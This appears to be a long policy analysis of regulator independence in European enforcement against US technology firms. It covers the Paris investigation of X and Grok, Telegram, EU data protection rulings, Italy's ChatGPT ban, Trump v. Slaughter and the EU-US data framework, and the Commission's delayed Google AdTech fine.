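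The case later came to look more political because of a book by Johanna Brousse, the head of the prosecutors' cybercrime section. *Cybercombattante*, which is about her work, was due to be published on 2 September 2026. According to *Elon Musk* (Noude, 2026), an article that appeared a few days before that date, Brousse uses the book to call for Musk to be placed under formal investigation and to describe her struggle with him. Her office had already made the same request to the judges in May, so her view was already known. She also writes that she has far more to lose than to gain.

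The book is good evidence against the idea that Brousse is a puppet, because obedient officials do not usually write books about their battles. But it also gives X a better argument than most it has used, because a prosecutor who publishes a personal account of an unfinished case, with a named suspect as the adversary, will struggle to convince that suspect's lawyers that she is impartial. Noude mentions X's protest after the February search but no response from X to the book. The judges now running the investigation did not write the book, which limits the damage.

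The other event involved the executive directly. On 13 October, the foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, accused Musk of "massive online harassment campaigns" against European leaders. According to *France accuses Elon Musk of 'online harassment' of Europe leaders* (Oduah, 2026), Barrot was warning about interference in the April and May 2027 presidential election, and said France would not tolerate foreign interference from anywhere. The week before, Musk had written about migration to France that those who support an "invasion" are "traitors who deserve the fate of all traitors".

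Barrot had grounds for complaint and, in Oduah's account, did not mention the criminal case. As foreign minister, he also had no authority over investigating judges. But Bothorel had complained of foreign interference in January 2025, so a minister was now publicly making the accusation that had started the investigation. French leaders had been more careful in February, when The European Conservative noted that none of them had commented on the search. Ministers can weaken the perceived independence of a case without affecting its actual independence, and they can easily avoid this by staying silent.

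### What X changed

X did change Grok, whatever it said in public. On 14 January 2026 it announced that Grok would no longer edit images of real people to put them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. Hendrix notes that later investigations found gaps in these limits.

X would probably have introduced similar limits without the French case. When it introduced them, prosecutors had confirmed only twelve days earlier that they would investigate the images, and the search of X's offices was still three weeks away. During those twelve days, newspapers around the world reported on the images, and regulators in several countries opened inquiries or sent questions. The French case may have added to the pressure, especially as it was already a criminal one.

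X refused to give the prosecutors its algorithm and data, but it acted on the images, which had drawn objections from around the world. One explanation is that a company gives in more readily when many enforcers agree, because it cannot plausibly accuse all of them of serving Macron. But the European Commission also wanted X to open up its data, and fined the company in December 2025 partly for not giving researchers access, according to the security newsletter *Musk Snubs French Authorities* (Uren, 2026). Another explanation is that the algorithm is valuable to X, while the ability to undress strangers was embarrassing and easy to restrict. The French case does not show which explanation is right.

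Since then xAI has tried to put the responsibility on users. Clubic's *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice* (2026) reports that xAI sued a user in July 2026 for allegedly getting around Grok's safeguards to make illegal images. Virginia and Oregon allege that the safeguards were poor to begin with. Their complaints cite safety guidelines that instructed Grok to "assume good faith" and stated that the words "teenage" and "girl" did not necessarily mean a minor. They also allege that xAI sent tens of thousands of incomplete reports to the American clearing house for child abuse reports, leaving the clearing house unable to act in 90% of cases. If the states are right, neither the French investigation nor the worldwide criticism had brought xAI close to full compliance.

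### Durov and Telegram

Brousse's section had investigated the head of a technology company before. In August 2024, French police arrested Pavel Durov, founder of the messaging service Telegram, at Le Bourget airport near Paris. Telegram, which is based in Dubai, had been ignoring requests from French investigators while child abuse material circulated on its channels. Durov received preliminary charges and could not leave France for more than six months. He and Telegram deny wrongdoing.

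Telegram quickly changed its behaviour. In September 2024 Durov announced that the company would respond to valid legal requests by giving authorities the phone numbers and IP addresses of users who broke its rules. X has made no comparable concession to the Paris prosecutors. The same section ran both investigations under the same law, so its formal independence cannot explain the difference.

Uren points to nationality, since Durov is a French citizen, whereas Musk is American and has the support of a government that shares his outlook. That support matters, but so does Durov's arrest in France. Musk has stayed away, and as of May the prosecutors had not tried to detain him. Telegram also had more to correct. Uren describes it as notoriously reluctant to cooperate before the arrest, with huge criminal marketplaces on the app, and thinks that X does enforce its rules, if imperfectly. Because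 the cases differ in so many ways, nobody can tell how much of X's resistance comes from American backing.

The comparison is more useful for judging Yaccarino's claim, made after the search, that the case was "a political vendetta against Americans". The section had already pursued a French citizen who ran a company in Dubai, and in 2026 it issued arrest warrants for executives of an Australian video site. It evidently has a policy of holding technology executives criminally responsible for what happens on their services. The policy was not created for Americans, though an American company may well find it too aggressive.

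## Data protection authorities: complete independence at home and as a condition for trusting foreign enforcers

French law forbids ministers to instruct the Paris prosecutors, but it lets the justice minister receive reports on individual cases and influence prosecutors' promotions. EU law gives governments much less influence over data protection authorities, which have had to act with "complete independence" since a 1995 directive. Before the EU lets Europeans' personal data flow freely to another country, it also has to consider whether that country's privacy enforcers are independent. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court made it much harder to describe the American enforcer as independent.

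### What "complete independence" rules out

The 1995 directive did not define "complete independence", and Germany read it narrowly. In each German Land, an authority supervised how companies handled personal data, and the Land's government could review its decisions. In *Commission v Germany* (CJEU, 2010), Germany argued that the authorities only had to be independent of the companies they supervised. It described the government's review as the administration checking its own work, solely to keep decisions within the law.

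The Court accepted that this was the purpose but still ruled against Germany, because oversight of any kind allowed a Land government to influence the authority's decisions, or even to cancel and replace those decisions. The EDPS (2010), the EU's data protection supervisor, summarised the ruling as meaning that an authority must not be part of the government, because the government may be an interested party. For example, it might want a company's databases for collecting taxes or catching criminals. It might also favour companies that matter to the regional economy, which would worry any foreign competitor.

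The Court held that the "mere risk" of political influence was enough for a breach, for two reasons. First, an authority that knows how its overseers usually decide may adapt its own decisions in advance, which the Court called "prior compliance". Ministers then have nothing to overturn, so an outsider would find no record of interference. Second, the authority must remain "above any suspicion of partiality", so perceived independence matters as well as actual independence.

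The Court was later more lenient with prosecutors who issue arrest warrants. It tolerated general instructions from ministers and accepted a judge's review as a safeguard against specific ones. A data protection authority, however, may take no instructions about its work, and a company's right to appeal to the courts does not justify government oversight of the authority.

The CJEU ruled against Austria in *European Commission v Republic of Austria* (2012), even though Austrian law already stated that the country's data protection commission took no instructions (EDRi, *EC refers Austria to ECJ for lack of independence of DPA*). SCL's *Austria Data Protection Fail* lists the Court's three objections: the commission's managing member was a federal official under supervision, its office was part of the Federal Chancellery, and the Chancellor had a right to information about its work. MediaLaws'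 *Commission v. Austria* adds that the staff were Chancellery civil servants. Peers (2014) describes the problem as a possible appearance of partiality. An official who hopes for promotion in the Chancellery has a reason to avoid displeasing it, even if nobody there gives an order.

French prosecutors, with their ties to the justice minister, would probably fail this test.

Hungary interfered with the independence of its data protection commissioner, András Jóri, by reorganising his office. He began a six-year term in 2008, but the government ended it in 2011, when it was replacing the office with a new authority, according to the European Commission's *Court of Justice upholds independence of data protection authorities* (2014). Hungarian law had allowed a commissioner's term to end early only on limited grounds, such as a long incapacity, a criminal conviction or a conflict of interest,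 according to SCL's *Data Protection Independence for Supervisors*. None of these grounds covered a reorganisation, and the CJEU ruled against Hungary in *Commission v Hungary* (2014).

This ruling partly answers the objection that a legislature can always undo its own delegation. A national parliament may redesign its data protection authority, but using the redesign to remove the authority's head breaks EU law, which the parliament cannot amend alone. The protection is slow, though, as the judgment came in the year Jóri's term would have ended anyway.

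The GDPR replaced the directive in 2018, and Articles 52 to 54 turn most of these rulings into written rules.

| Country | What the Court objected to | The GDPR's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Governments could review and replace decisions | Members must stay free of direct and indirect influence, and neither seek nor take instructions (Article 52) |
| Austria | The Chancellery housed and staffed the authority and supervised its managing member | The authority chooses and directs its own staff, and has adequate resources and a separate public budget (Article 52) |
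| Hungary | A reorganisation cut short the head's term | Terms last at least four years (Article 54), and dismissal requires serious misconduct or a failure to meet the conditions of the job (Article 53) |

The three articles do not mention a minister's right to information, so that part of the Austrian ruling still depends on the general ban on indirect influence.

### The objection from democracy

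Germany also argued that officials who can ban a company from processing data exercise public power, and that in a democracy a minister who answers to parliament should supervise them. This objection applies well beyond data protection.

The Court replied that democracy allows public bodies outside the ministries, provided they obey the law and the courts can review what they do. Parliament can define an authority's powers and require it to report, and either parliament or the government can appoint its head. The Court thought it "inconceivable" that parliament should have no influence over such an authority.

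This answer works well for unlawful decisions but less well for lawful, unwise ones. If an authority spends years on trivial complaints and ignores a dangerous product, a court will often find nothing unlawful to correct, and voters can't remove the people responsible. The power of appointment also gives politicians back some of the influence that the Court took away, because a government can choose a head who is likely to do what it wants without being instructed.

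It can also choose somebody with ties to the industry. In September 2025, Niamh Sweeney, a former head of public policy at Facebook Ireland, became one of Ireland's three data protection commissioners, according to PPC Land (2026), a trade news site. The Irish authority supervises Facebook's owner, Meta. Sweeney may well be scrupulous, but "above any suspicion" is a demanding standard. The GDPR's conflict-of-interest rules cover what members do in office and afterwards, not where they worked before.

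### Italy blocks ChatGPT

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, when it had no establishment in the EU. On 20 March 2023 a fault let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an emergency order banning OpenAI from processing Italian users' data. It cited the breach and concerns about training data, transparency and users' ages. OpenAI suspended ChatGPT in Italy. On 11 April the Garante suspended the ban and gave OpenAI a list of changes to make.

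The block prompted OpenAI to make changes. Within weeks, the company had introduced a privacy notice, an age check and a way for people to keep their data out of training, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

The Garante then took much longer to punish the original offences. It notified OpenAI of formal proceedings in January 2024, and that November it imposed a fine of €15 million and ordered a six-month public information campaign across the Italian media. It found that OpenAI lacked a proper legal basis for training on personal data, informed people poorly, had no age check at launch, and never reported the March 2023 breach to the Garante. OpenAI had also failed to run an information campaign the Garante ordered in 2023.

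The one-stop shop, which gives a single authority the lead in cross-border cases, applies only to companies with an establishment in the EU. Any national authority may act on its own against a company without one, which is why Italy could block ChatGPT in 2023. OpenAI had incorporated an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the block, but Ireland's Data Protection Commission did not formally recognise it as OpenAI's EU establishment until 15 February 2024. That was 20 days after Italy's authority, the Garante, had begun formal proceedings and more than eight months before it fined OpenAI.

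### Why the Court of Rome annulled the fine

OpenAI challenged the fine on ten grounds. As ADVANT Nctm's *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority's Order* (2026) explains, the Court of Rome annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026 after considering only the first ground, jurisdiction.

The court relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities. Under that opinion, if a company sets up its main EU establishment while a case is under way, the case moves to the authority there unless a final decision already exists. The Garante argued, reasonably, that the offences it punished had ended before the Irish authority took the lead, and that it had sent that authority the documents on continuing offences. The court found no exception for offences that had ended. If jurisdiction depended on whether an offence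 was continuing, a judge would have to examine the offence before deciding which authority was entitled to handle it.

A national authority can still take urgent provisional measures, or handle a case that affects only its own residents, but neither exception applied to the fine. Other authorities with open files on ChatGPT had already passed them to the Irish authority. The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law, so the judgment did not clear the company. ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish authority to take up the allegations.

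The Garante had all the protection from politicians that Articles 52 to 54 provide, but it lost because the case had passed to another authority. European pressure may have contributed to that transfer. The Cross-Border Data Forum credits the 2023 investigations with helping to push OpenAI and other AI companies to establish themselves in Europe, which moves a case to a single lead authority.

OpenAI's conduct largely fits the argument for insulating regulators from politics, but it is weak evidence that the Garante's independence explains that conduct. OpenAI changed the product in 2023 and later challenged the fine in court. According to PPC Land's summary, its ten grounds dealt with jurisdiction, the GDPR's territorial reach, the alleged violations and proportionality, and none alleged a political motive. However, the fine was small for a company of OpenAI's size, and with a winning argument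 about jurisdiction, OpenAI had little reason to campaign against Italian politicians. A simpler explanation for the 2023 changes is that OpenAI could not offer ChatGPT in Italy until it satisfied the Garante.

It is uncertain whether the Irish authority will complete this work. By March 2026, no other European authority had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch. However, the Irish authority has won concessions from AI companies without fining them. In 2024 it persuaded Meta to pause, for nearly a year, its plans to train AI on Europeans' public posts. It also asked the Irish High Court to stop X from training Grok on such posts, and X agreed to stop permanently.

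Its fines have been less effective so far. PPC Land reports that noyb, a privacy group founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, claimed Ireland had collected only 0.6% of the fines it had imposed on large companies, with billions still under appeal. Portugal's authority, which the same rules protect, opened 3,201 cases in 2025 and issued two fines totaling €47,000. An authority can be independent of ministers and still lack the staff or procedures to penalize violations.

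### Judging another country's enforcer

Italy can hand a case to Ireland because EU law gives both countries' data protection authorities the same protection from politicians. For a country outside the EU, the European Commission has to assess the authorities' independence itself. It does so when deciding whether to issue an adequacy decision, which lets personal data flow freely to a country whose data protection is "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. Article 45 of the GDPR requires the Commission to consider whether the country has independent supervisory authorities that function effectively.

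The current decision on the United States dates from 2023 and covers only companies that join the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. These companies publicly promise to follow privacy principles, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the main enforcer of these promises. More than 3,700 organisations were taking part in November 2026, according to *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026).

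Under the Framework, Europeans depend on a US enforcer to act against US companies, and they have to guess whether the president can stop it. Usually the positions are reversed, as when Paris prosecutors investigate X and Americans have to guess whether French politicians can influence the case.

Until recently, the FTC's independence looked well protected. Its five commissioners served seven-year terms, and a 1914 law allowed the president to remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump fired the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He cited none of these grounds and told them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued over her removal.

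On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, six of the nine US Supreme Court justices overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had limited the president's power to fire FTC commissioners. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases in-house and sues companies for penalties. The majority regarded all of this as executive power, which the Constitution gives to the president, so Congress may not stop the president from firing the people who exercise it.

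The majority's argument about accountability closely resembles the one that failed for Germany in 2010. The majority said the people should know "whom to blame—and whom to fire" when officials use power badly. It added that agencies free of the president's control often become more subservient to Congress. Research on American mergers gives this last claim some support, since companies in the districts of powerful committee members received gentler antitrust treatment.

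The American and European positions are now very hard to reconcile. If Congress created a privacy enforcer that had the FTC's powers and satisfied the Court of Justice, its members' protection from dismissal would be unconstitutional.

### How much of the Framework depends on the FTC

Within hours of the judgment, noyb's *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026) called on the Commission to withdraw the adequacy decision, which it said relied on the FTC 259 times. The count shows how central the FTC is, but many of those passages presumably describe its powers, which the ruling did not change. *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter* (Talus, 2026), a letter from the EDPB's chair, cites better evidence from the decision's own reasoning, in which the Commission explicitly mentioned the limits on removing commissioners when it described the FTC as independent. The letter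 asks the Commission to assess whether the ruling affects the decision.

Verfassungsblog's *Trump v Slaughter and Transatlantic Data Flows* (2026) argues that the president's power to fire FTC commissioners without cause is enough to fail the European standard of independence, even though the Supreme Court did not directly decide whether the FTC has to obey presidential orders. The Hungarian case supports this view, since Hungary lost for removing a single commissioner early.

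American and European officials are less worried. Alex Greenstein, who runs the Framework at the US Commerce Department, told a conference in November 2026 that he saw no practical impact, because the FTC's commissioners could still enforce the law and were still obliged to. He also noted that a complaint reaches the FTC only after the company itself, an independent complaints body and binding arbitration have had a chance to resolve it. Duball reports that Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission mostly shared his confidence, though she described the Commission's assessment as ongoing.

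Greenstein's first point would not have helped a European government, since Germany could also say that its authorities still had all their powers and that nobody was misusing the oversight. His second point is better, but companies presumably take the earlier stages more seriously because the FTC can act if those stages fail.

The best defence of the Framework is that Article 45 requires the Commission to take independence into account, and that "essentially equivalent" does not mean identical. A court could find that the other stages, together with the FTC's record, provide enough protection. Verfassungsblog instead treats independence as a strict precondition, relying on the EU treaties, which require independent supervision of data protection. The Court of Justice has not yet had to choose between these readings for a foreign privacy regulator that polices companies.

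### The court for surveillance complaints

The Framework also covers access to data by American intelligence agencies, which the FTC does not supervise. The Court of Justice annulled the two earlier agreements, Safe Harbor in 2015 and Privacy Shield in 2020, because of this access. To meet the Court's objections, President Biden created the Data Protection Review Court in 2022 to hear Europeans' complaints about surveillance. It is part of the Justice Department, not the judiciary. Its judges serve fixed terms, and the attorney general may remove them only for causes such as misconduct or incapacity.

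Some critics said that Trump v. Slaughter "applies equally" to these judges. Christakis, Propp and Swire (2026) reject this in *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data-transfer redress mechanism*. They are partly defending their own idea, since they suggested basing such a body on an executive order in 2022, but they give three reasons, any one of which would be enough to reject the claim.

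1. The ruling restricts Congress. The judges' protection comes from an executive order and a Justice Department regulation, and American courts hold the executive to its own regulations while they remain in force. The Supreme Court did so in United States v. Nixon, in which a regulation protected the Watergate special prosecutor.
2. The Supreme Court expressly left open whether the law may protect judges on tribunals outside the regular judiciary, such as the Tax Court.
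3. The review court's judges have narrow duties, and a department head appoints them. Earlier precedents, which the ruling left standing, allow Congress to protect such "inferior officers" from dismissal without cause.

This is a convincing account of American law. But a suspicious European might not feel reassured, because the first reason rests on a regulation that the executive made and can repeal. Christakis and colleagues reply that repeal requires a public, reasoned procedure, and that the Commission made its adequacy decision conditional on the regulation staying in place. A president who wanted to control the review court would therefore have to do so openly and put the Framework at risk. This is close to the kind of override Majone wanted, in which politicians can interfere, but only openly and with consequences.

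James (2026) reports in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* that Trump dismissed two members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board without cause. The board checks how intelligence agencies treat privacy. According to Verfassungsblog, Democrats whom Trump removed from intelligence oversight bodies maintain that he violated an executive order meant to bind him, and the dispute is still in the courts. Even if they win, foreign governments will have seen that the order did not prevent the dismissals.

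### A repair the president could make alone

Verfassungsblog suggests using the same method for the FTC. The president could issue an executive order restoring the agency's independence, or at least the independence of the part responsible for European data. Because the president would be limiting himself, the order would avoid the constitutional problem that defeated the 1914 law. It would bind the executive until a president publicly repealed it.

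The Commission could then make its adequacy decision conditional on the order, as it did with the review court. If the president broke the promise, American companies would lose their easiest way of receiving European data, so the president has some reason to keep it. In Perino's model of delegation, people believe a promise only if breaking it would hurt the government at least as much as keeping it. Whether the threat of losing the Framework would deter a particular president depends on how much that president wants to control a particular case.

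According to Verfassungsblog, any of this is unlikely to happen because it requires good faith on both sides. The president would also have to issue an order giving up a power he had just won in the Supreme Court.

### Who could end the Framework

The adequacy decision remains in force until the Commission withdraws it or the Court of Justice annuls it. The Commission must review it if circumstances change, but *SCOTUS Ruling Calls into Question EU-U.S. Personal Data Flows* (2026), by the American law firm Wilson Sonsini, calls a withdrawal unlikely "in the current geopolitical context". The Commission has to judge whether the US president has too much power over the FTC while he is threatening the EU with tariffs, so its silence is poor evidence that it thinks the FTC is still independent.

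The courts are harder to pressure. Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision, and lost on 3 September 2025. His appeal, case C-703/25 P, was awaiting judgment from the Court of Justice in late November 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe* (2025) sets out his four grounds. Two concern how the review court's judges are appointed and removed, and whether an executive order alone can establish a tribunal. The other two concern intelligence agencies' bulk collection of data. The judgment may not settle the question of the FTC, because none of the grounds mentions it and the General Court assessed the decision on the facts as they stood in 2023.

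Latombe may also lose without the Court of Justice answering any of the four. Bird & Bird's *EU-US Data Privacy Framework Survives Legal Challenge* explains that a person who challenges a Commission decision directly must show that it concerns them individually. The General Court dismissed Latombe's claims without deciding whether he had shown this. Experts quoted by the Cross-Border Data Forum say that the Court of Justice must consider such requirements even if nobody raises them.

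Schrems did not have to meet this requirement in his two earlier cases, both of which he won, because he sued in Ireland and the Irish courts referred the question to the Court of Justice. In August 2026 he said his lawyers were drafting a new challenge based on Trump v. Slaughter, but he had not filed it by 19 November. In *Supreme Court Decision Raises New Questions for EU-US Data Transfers*, Dvoretzky, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues (2026) see at least a reasonable possibility that the Court of Justice will strike down the adequacy decision when a challenge reaches it, and they advise companies to plan for that.

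### What AI companies can do

An AI developer that runs its models in the United States constantly sends European data there, including users' prompts and account details, and perhaps conversations it wants to use for training. If it relied only on the Framework and the Framework were annulled, it would quickly have to find another legal basis. The usual alternative is a contract containing the Commission's standard clauses, in which the American recipient promises the European sender to protect the data. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, for example, could sign such a contract with its American parent. Dvoretzky and colleagues note that many companies already have these contracts while also relying on the Framework.

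Lawyers disagree about whether the ruling also weakens the contracts. A company that uses them must assess whether American law and practice protect the data. Wilson Sonsini observes that these assessments have generally assumed an independent FTC, and advises companies to consider whether to revise them. Christakis and colleagues reply that the contracts never depended on the FTC, because the people whose data is transferred can enforce them, the sender must stop the transfers if the recipient cannot comply, and the sender's own data protection authority supervises it. Their argument seems stronger, and Klingvall also said that the ruling leaves the contracts unaffected. But revising an assessment takes little work, so a cautious company may as well do it.

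The rules on surveillance are the greater danger to AI companies. If the Court of Justice struck down the Framework only because of the FTC, companies with contracts could keep transferring data. If it found that Europeans no longer had an effective remedy against American intelligence agencies, the contracts would be at risk too, because a promise by OpenAI's parent company cannot bind an intelligence agency. A developer might then have to store and process European data in Europe, which is expensive for a company with most of its computing capacity and engineers in the United States.

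Contracts also change the enforcer. Under the Framework, the FTC polices the American company, but under a contract the European authority can act against the subsidiary that sends the data. The Irish authority fills this role for most large American developers. It has shown that it will punish unlawful transfers, as almost all of the €531 million in fines it issued in 2025 came from one decision on TikTok's transfers of European data.

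## Competition law: a political decision-maker checked by courts

The EU leaves its most important competition cases to politicians. The commissioners who decide whether to fine a foreign technology company also negotiate tariffs with that company's home government. In data protection, by contrast, the EU forbids European governments to supervise their own authorities, and it asks whether an American president can dismiss the officials who enforce companies' privacy promises. The usual defence of leaving competition cases to politicians is that the company can challenge the decision in an independent court.

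### Independence for national authorities only

Under Article 4 of Directive 2019/1, the people who decide antitrust cases at national competition authorities may not seek or take instructions from a government or anyone else, and a government may not dismiss them for doing their job properly. A government may issue general policy rules, but not rules about a specific investigation.

The directive does not cover the Commission, but Article 17 of the Treaty on European Union requires the Commission to be "completely independent", as Küsters (2026) notes in *Making Enforcement Negotiable?*, a brief for the Italian think tank IAI. Commissioners may not take instructions from any government. This rule protects them from pressure by the German or US government, for example, but not from pressure by other commissioners. If the trade commissioner objects to an antitrust fine, the objection is not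 an outside instruction, because the trade commissioner is a member of the body that decides on the fine.

A case can also move from an authority protected from political pressure to one exposed to it. In June 2021 the French competition authority, which ministers cannot instruct, fined Google €220 million over its advertising technology. Later that month the Commission opened a wider investigation of the same business, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Impact of the EC decision on Google's AdTech*. Once the Commission opens proceedings, national authorities lose the power to apply the EU competition rules to that case.

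The college of commissioners is quite a good defence against pressure from a single country. *Google AdTech case highlights growing politicisation of competition enforcement*, by the law firm Macfarlanes, gives several examples. In 2019 the Commission blocked the merger of Siemens' and Alstom's rail businesses, although the French and German governments had campaigned for it. In 2001 it blocked General Electric's merger with Honeywell despite President Bush's concerns. Commissioners from countries with no stake in a deal have little reason to support it. But a tariff on European exports is harder to resist, because nearly every commissioner comes from a country that would lose from it.

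### From the case team to the college

An antitrust case that ends in a fine usually goes through five stages.

1. A case team in the Commission's competition department investigates. If it finds enough evidence, the Commission sends the company a statement of objections, which sets out the charges.
2. The company reads the file, replies in writing and can ask for an oral hearing. A hearing officer from outside the competition department checks that the procedure is fair.
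3. The case team drafts a decision. The Commission's lawyers review it, and other departments with an interest may comment.
4. A committee of officials from the national competition authorities gives its opinion on the draft and the fine. The Commission must take the opinion seriously but need not follow it.
5. The 27 commissioners adopt the decision, either at a meeting or by written procedure. In a written procedure the draft circulates among them and takes effect unless somebody objects before the deadline.

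A trade commissioner's staff can raise concerns informally at any stage, and the trade department may comment on the draft. At the end, any commissioner can formally ask to suspend a written procedure so that the college has to discuss the draft. A simple majority can adopt it, but Macfarlanes notes that the commissioners normally proceed by consensus and follow the competition commissioner's proposal. A commissioner who would lose a vote can therefore still obtain a delay. The commissioners who vote have generally not attended the hearing, so they would struggle to dispute the evidence, but they can easily form a view about the timing.

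### Four days in September 2025

Google runs software that publishers use to sell advertising space, tools that advertisers use to buy it, and an exchange called AdX that connects the two. The Commission concluded that Google had rigged this system in favour of AdX. For example, the publishers' software sent AdX the value of the best rival bid.

The EU and the United States had reached a trade deal on 27 July 2025, but when the decision was ready, the EU was still waiting for Washington to cut its tariff on European cars from 27.5% to 15%, as promised. Crofts, Vasant and Hirst (2025) of the news service MLex first reported what followed in *Google's adtech fine pulled at last minute over EU-US trade tensions*.

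On Friday 29 August, Google learned that the Commission would conclude the case on Monday 1 September. Over the weekend Gail Slater, head of antitrust at the US Justice Department, emailed her counterpart in Brussels to suggest a delay. The staff of Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, declined. On Monday morning the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, moved to suspend the decision, and the Commission put it on hold hours before the planned announcement. MLex called his intervention highly irregular.

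Slater's own department was suing Google over the same business and wanted a court to break it up, so her email was not simply an attempt to rescue the company. Crofts and colleagues understood her to be arguing that antitrust cases should stay separate from trade talks, which Ribera presumably also wanted. Announcing the fine during those talks would have made that harder.

The Commission denied the report. It said that the investigation was still going on, that no decision existed, and that the US Justice Department had played no part (Stieffatre, *European Commission denies that Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič has intervened*). But its spokesperson also called such decisions collegial and said that "All members have their say", which is how a trade commissioner can stop a fine. Šefčovič himself hardly denied intervening. On 3 September he said that using internal procedures was "nothing out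 of the ordinary" (Crofts, 2025, *Šefčovič says 'procedures exist for a reason' after blocking EU's Google fine*). He also said that he supported the investigation.

Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government on competition, called the delay an alarming precedent for the independence of European antitrust enforcement. Its chairman, Tomaso Duso, said that the protection of competition "must not become a pawn of the Trump administration" (Foo, *Google adtech fine on hold as EU awaits lower US car duties*, Reuters).

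Others defended the delay. *EU's retreat over Google fine sets dangerous precedent for antitrust enforcers* (Crofts, Hirst and colleagues, 2025) reported that European carmakers would owe an extra $500 million for August alone if Washington kept the higher tariff. Compared with that, a fine that could wait a few weeks does not look urgent. In Di Sario's *Blackmail or realpolitik?* (2025), the trade researcher David Kleimann called the delay "very tactical" and thought the Commission had not given up on applying its laws. Suzanne Vergnolle, a law professor, also thought a delay was justified. But she saw a conflict of interest between the Commission's two jobs, and said the dispute would never have arisen if another body enforced the digital rules.

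On 5 September the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion, its second-largest competition fine. The amount reportedly included a 60% increase because Google had broken the rules before. Ribera promised to apply the rules "without fear or favour".

It is not publicly known why the Commission went ahead so soon, when one of Foo's sources had expected a delay of up to a month. Publicity may have helped, since waiting another month would have been much easier if the story had stayed secret. Majone wanted politicians to be able to overrule an agency only in the open and with some political damage to themselves. The leak to MLex had roughly that effect, although no rule required the disclosure. The Commission had first paused to avoid endangering the US car tariff cut, but it went ahead before the United States formally made the cut later in September, backdated to August.

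Ribera's statement pointed out that an American judge had ruled that April that Google had illegally monopolised parts of the same market. This was probably meant to head off claims of anti-American bias, but President Trump still called the fine unfair and threatened to retaliate. Google said that the changes the Commission wanted would "hurt thousands of European businesses". It had also complained of procedural errors during the investigation, and the Commission answers those complaints in its decision, *Google* (2025).

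MLex describes two earlier episodes. In November 2024 the previous competition commissioner, Margrethe Vestager, kept a fine on Meta down to €798 million to avoid angering the newly elected Trump. In early 2025 the Commission postponed fines on Apple and Meta under the Digital Markets Act as its negotiators were arriving in Washington, and imposed them a couple of weeks later. The companies were still fined in all three episodes, but trade seems to have influenced the timing or size of the fines.

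### The slower decision about a sale

The €2.95 billion fine may matter less to Google than the changes it may have to make to its business. Campaign groups put Google's EU revenue at about €288 million a day, so the fine equals about ten days' revenue. The Commission also ordered Google to stop favouring AdX and to propose, within 60 days, a way to end its conflicts of interest. The Commission's preliminary view was that Google could end them only by selling part of its business.

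Google sent its proposal in November 2025. In March 2026 the Commission gave itself more time to study the proposal, and by September it had set no date for a decision, according to Euractiv's *Un an après, l'UE bute à nouveau sur le démantèlement* (2026). Johnny Ryan of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties suggested to Euractiv that Brussels had hoped the American courts would break up the business so that Brussels wouldn't have to.

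On 2 September 2026 Judge Leonie Brinkema refused to order a sale of Google's ad exchange, as Constantin (2026) reports in *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*. She instead ordered Google to make its tools work with rivals' tools and to let publishers take their data elsewhere. She wrote that a breakup was "neither realistic nor needed", according to Kirkwood (2026) in *Can the EU Still Break Up Google?*. The Commission replied that its own procedure is independent of the American one.

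Campaigners blame the slow pace on fear of tariffs. They may be right, but Brinkema, who had no exports to protect from tariffs, also thought a sale was the wrong remedy, partly because the pieces of Google's system are so closely integrated. A Commission with no trade responsibilities could easily have hesitated too. Outsiders have no good way to tell whether an enforcer is slow because the case is difficult or because it is afraid. While the Commission handles both trade and competition enforcement, people will tend to suspect fear.

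### Can a court make up for a political decision-maker?

Human rights law treats a large competition fine as a criminal penalty, and anyone facing a criminal penalty is entitled to an independent tribunal. The Commission is not an independent tribunal, but European courts have allowed it to impose these fines because an independent court can review its decisions afterwards.

In Menarini Diagnostics v Italy (2011), the European Court of Human Rights considered a €6 million fine that Italy's competition authority had imposed on a drug company for collusion over diabetes tests. The court held that an administrative body may impose such a fine if a court with full jurisdiction can then quash the decision on any question of fact or law. Six of the seven judges thought the Italian courts had met this standard. The seventh thought the courts had checked only whether the authority acted lawfully,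 without reviewing its assessment of the case.

The EU has not joined the human rights convention, so Menarini did not bind it. But in December 2011 the Court of Justice adopted a similar standard in KME and Chalkor. Copper tube makers fined by the Commission for running cartels complained that the General Court had deferred to the Commission. The Court of Justice dismissed their appeals, but it held that judges may not use the Commission's discretion as a reason to skip an in-depth review of the law and the facts. They must check that the evidence is accurate, reliable and complete, and that it supports the conclusions. They can also replace the fine with one of their own.

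The courts' formal power of review is limited. With few exceptions, the judges consider only the objections that the company raises, and they can annul, but not rewrite, a finding that the company broke the law. American companies have still won some very large cases.

The Commission fined Qualcomm €997 million in 2018 for paying Apple to use only Qualcomm chips. The General Court annulled the decision in 2022. It found that the Commission had kept poor records of its meetings with other companies and had not properly considered that Apple had no technical alternative for most of the chips it needed. The Commission did not appeal.

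Intel needed much longer to overturn its fine. The Commission fined it €1.06 billion in 2009, mainly over rebates to computer makers. The General Court first upheld the fine, but the Court of Justice sent the case back. The General Court then annulled the fine in 2022, and the Court of Justice confirmed the annulment in 2024. Between those two rulings, the Commission imposed a new fine of €376 million for the conduct that the courts had not cleared.

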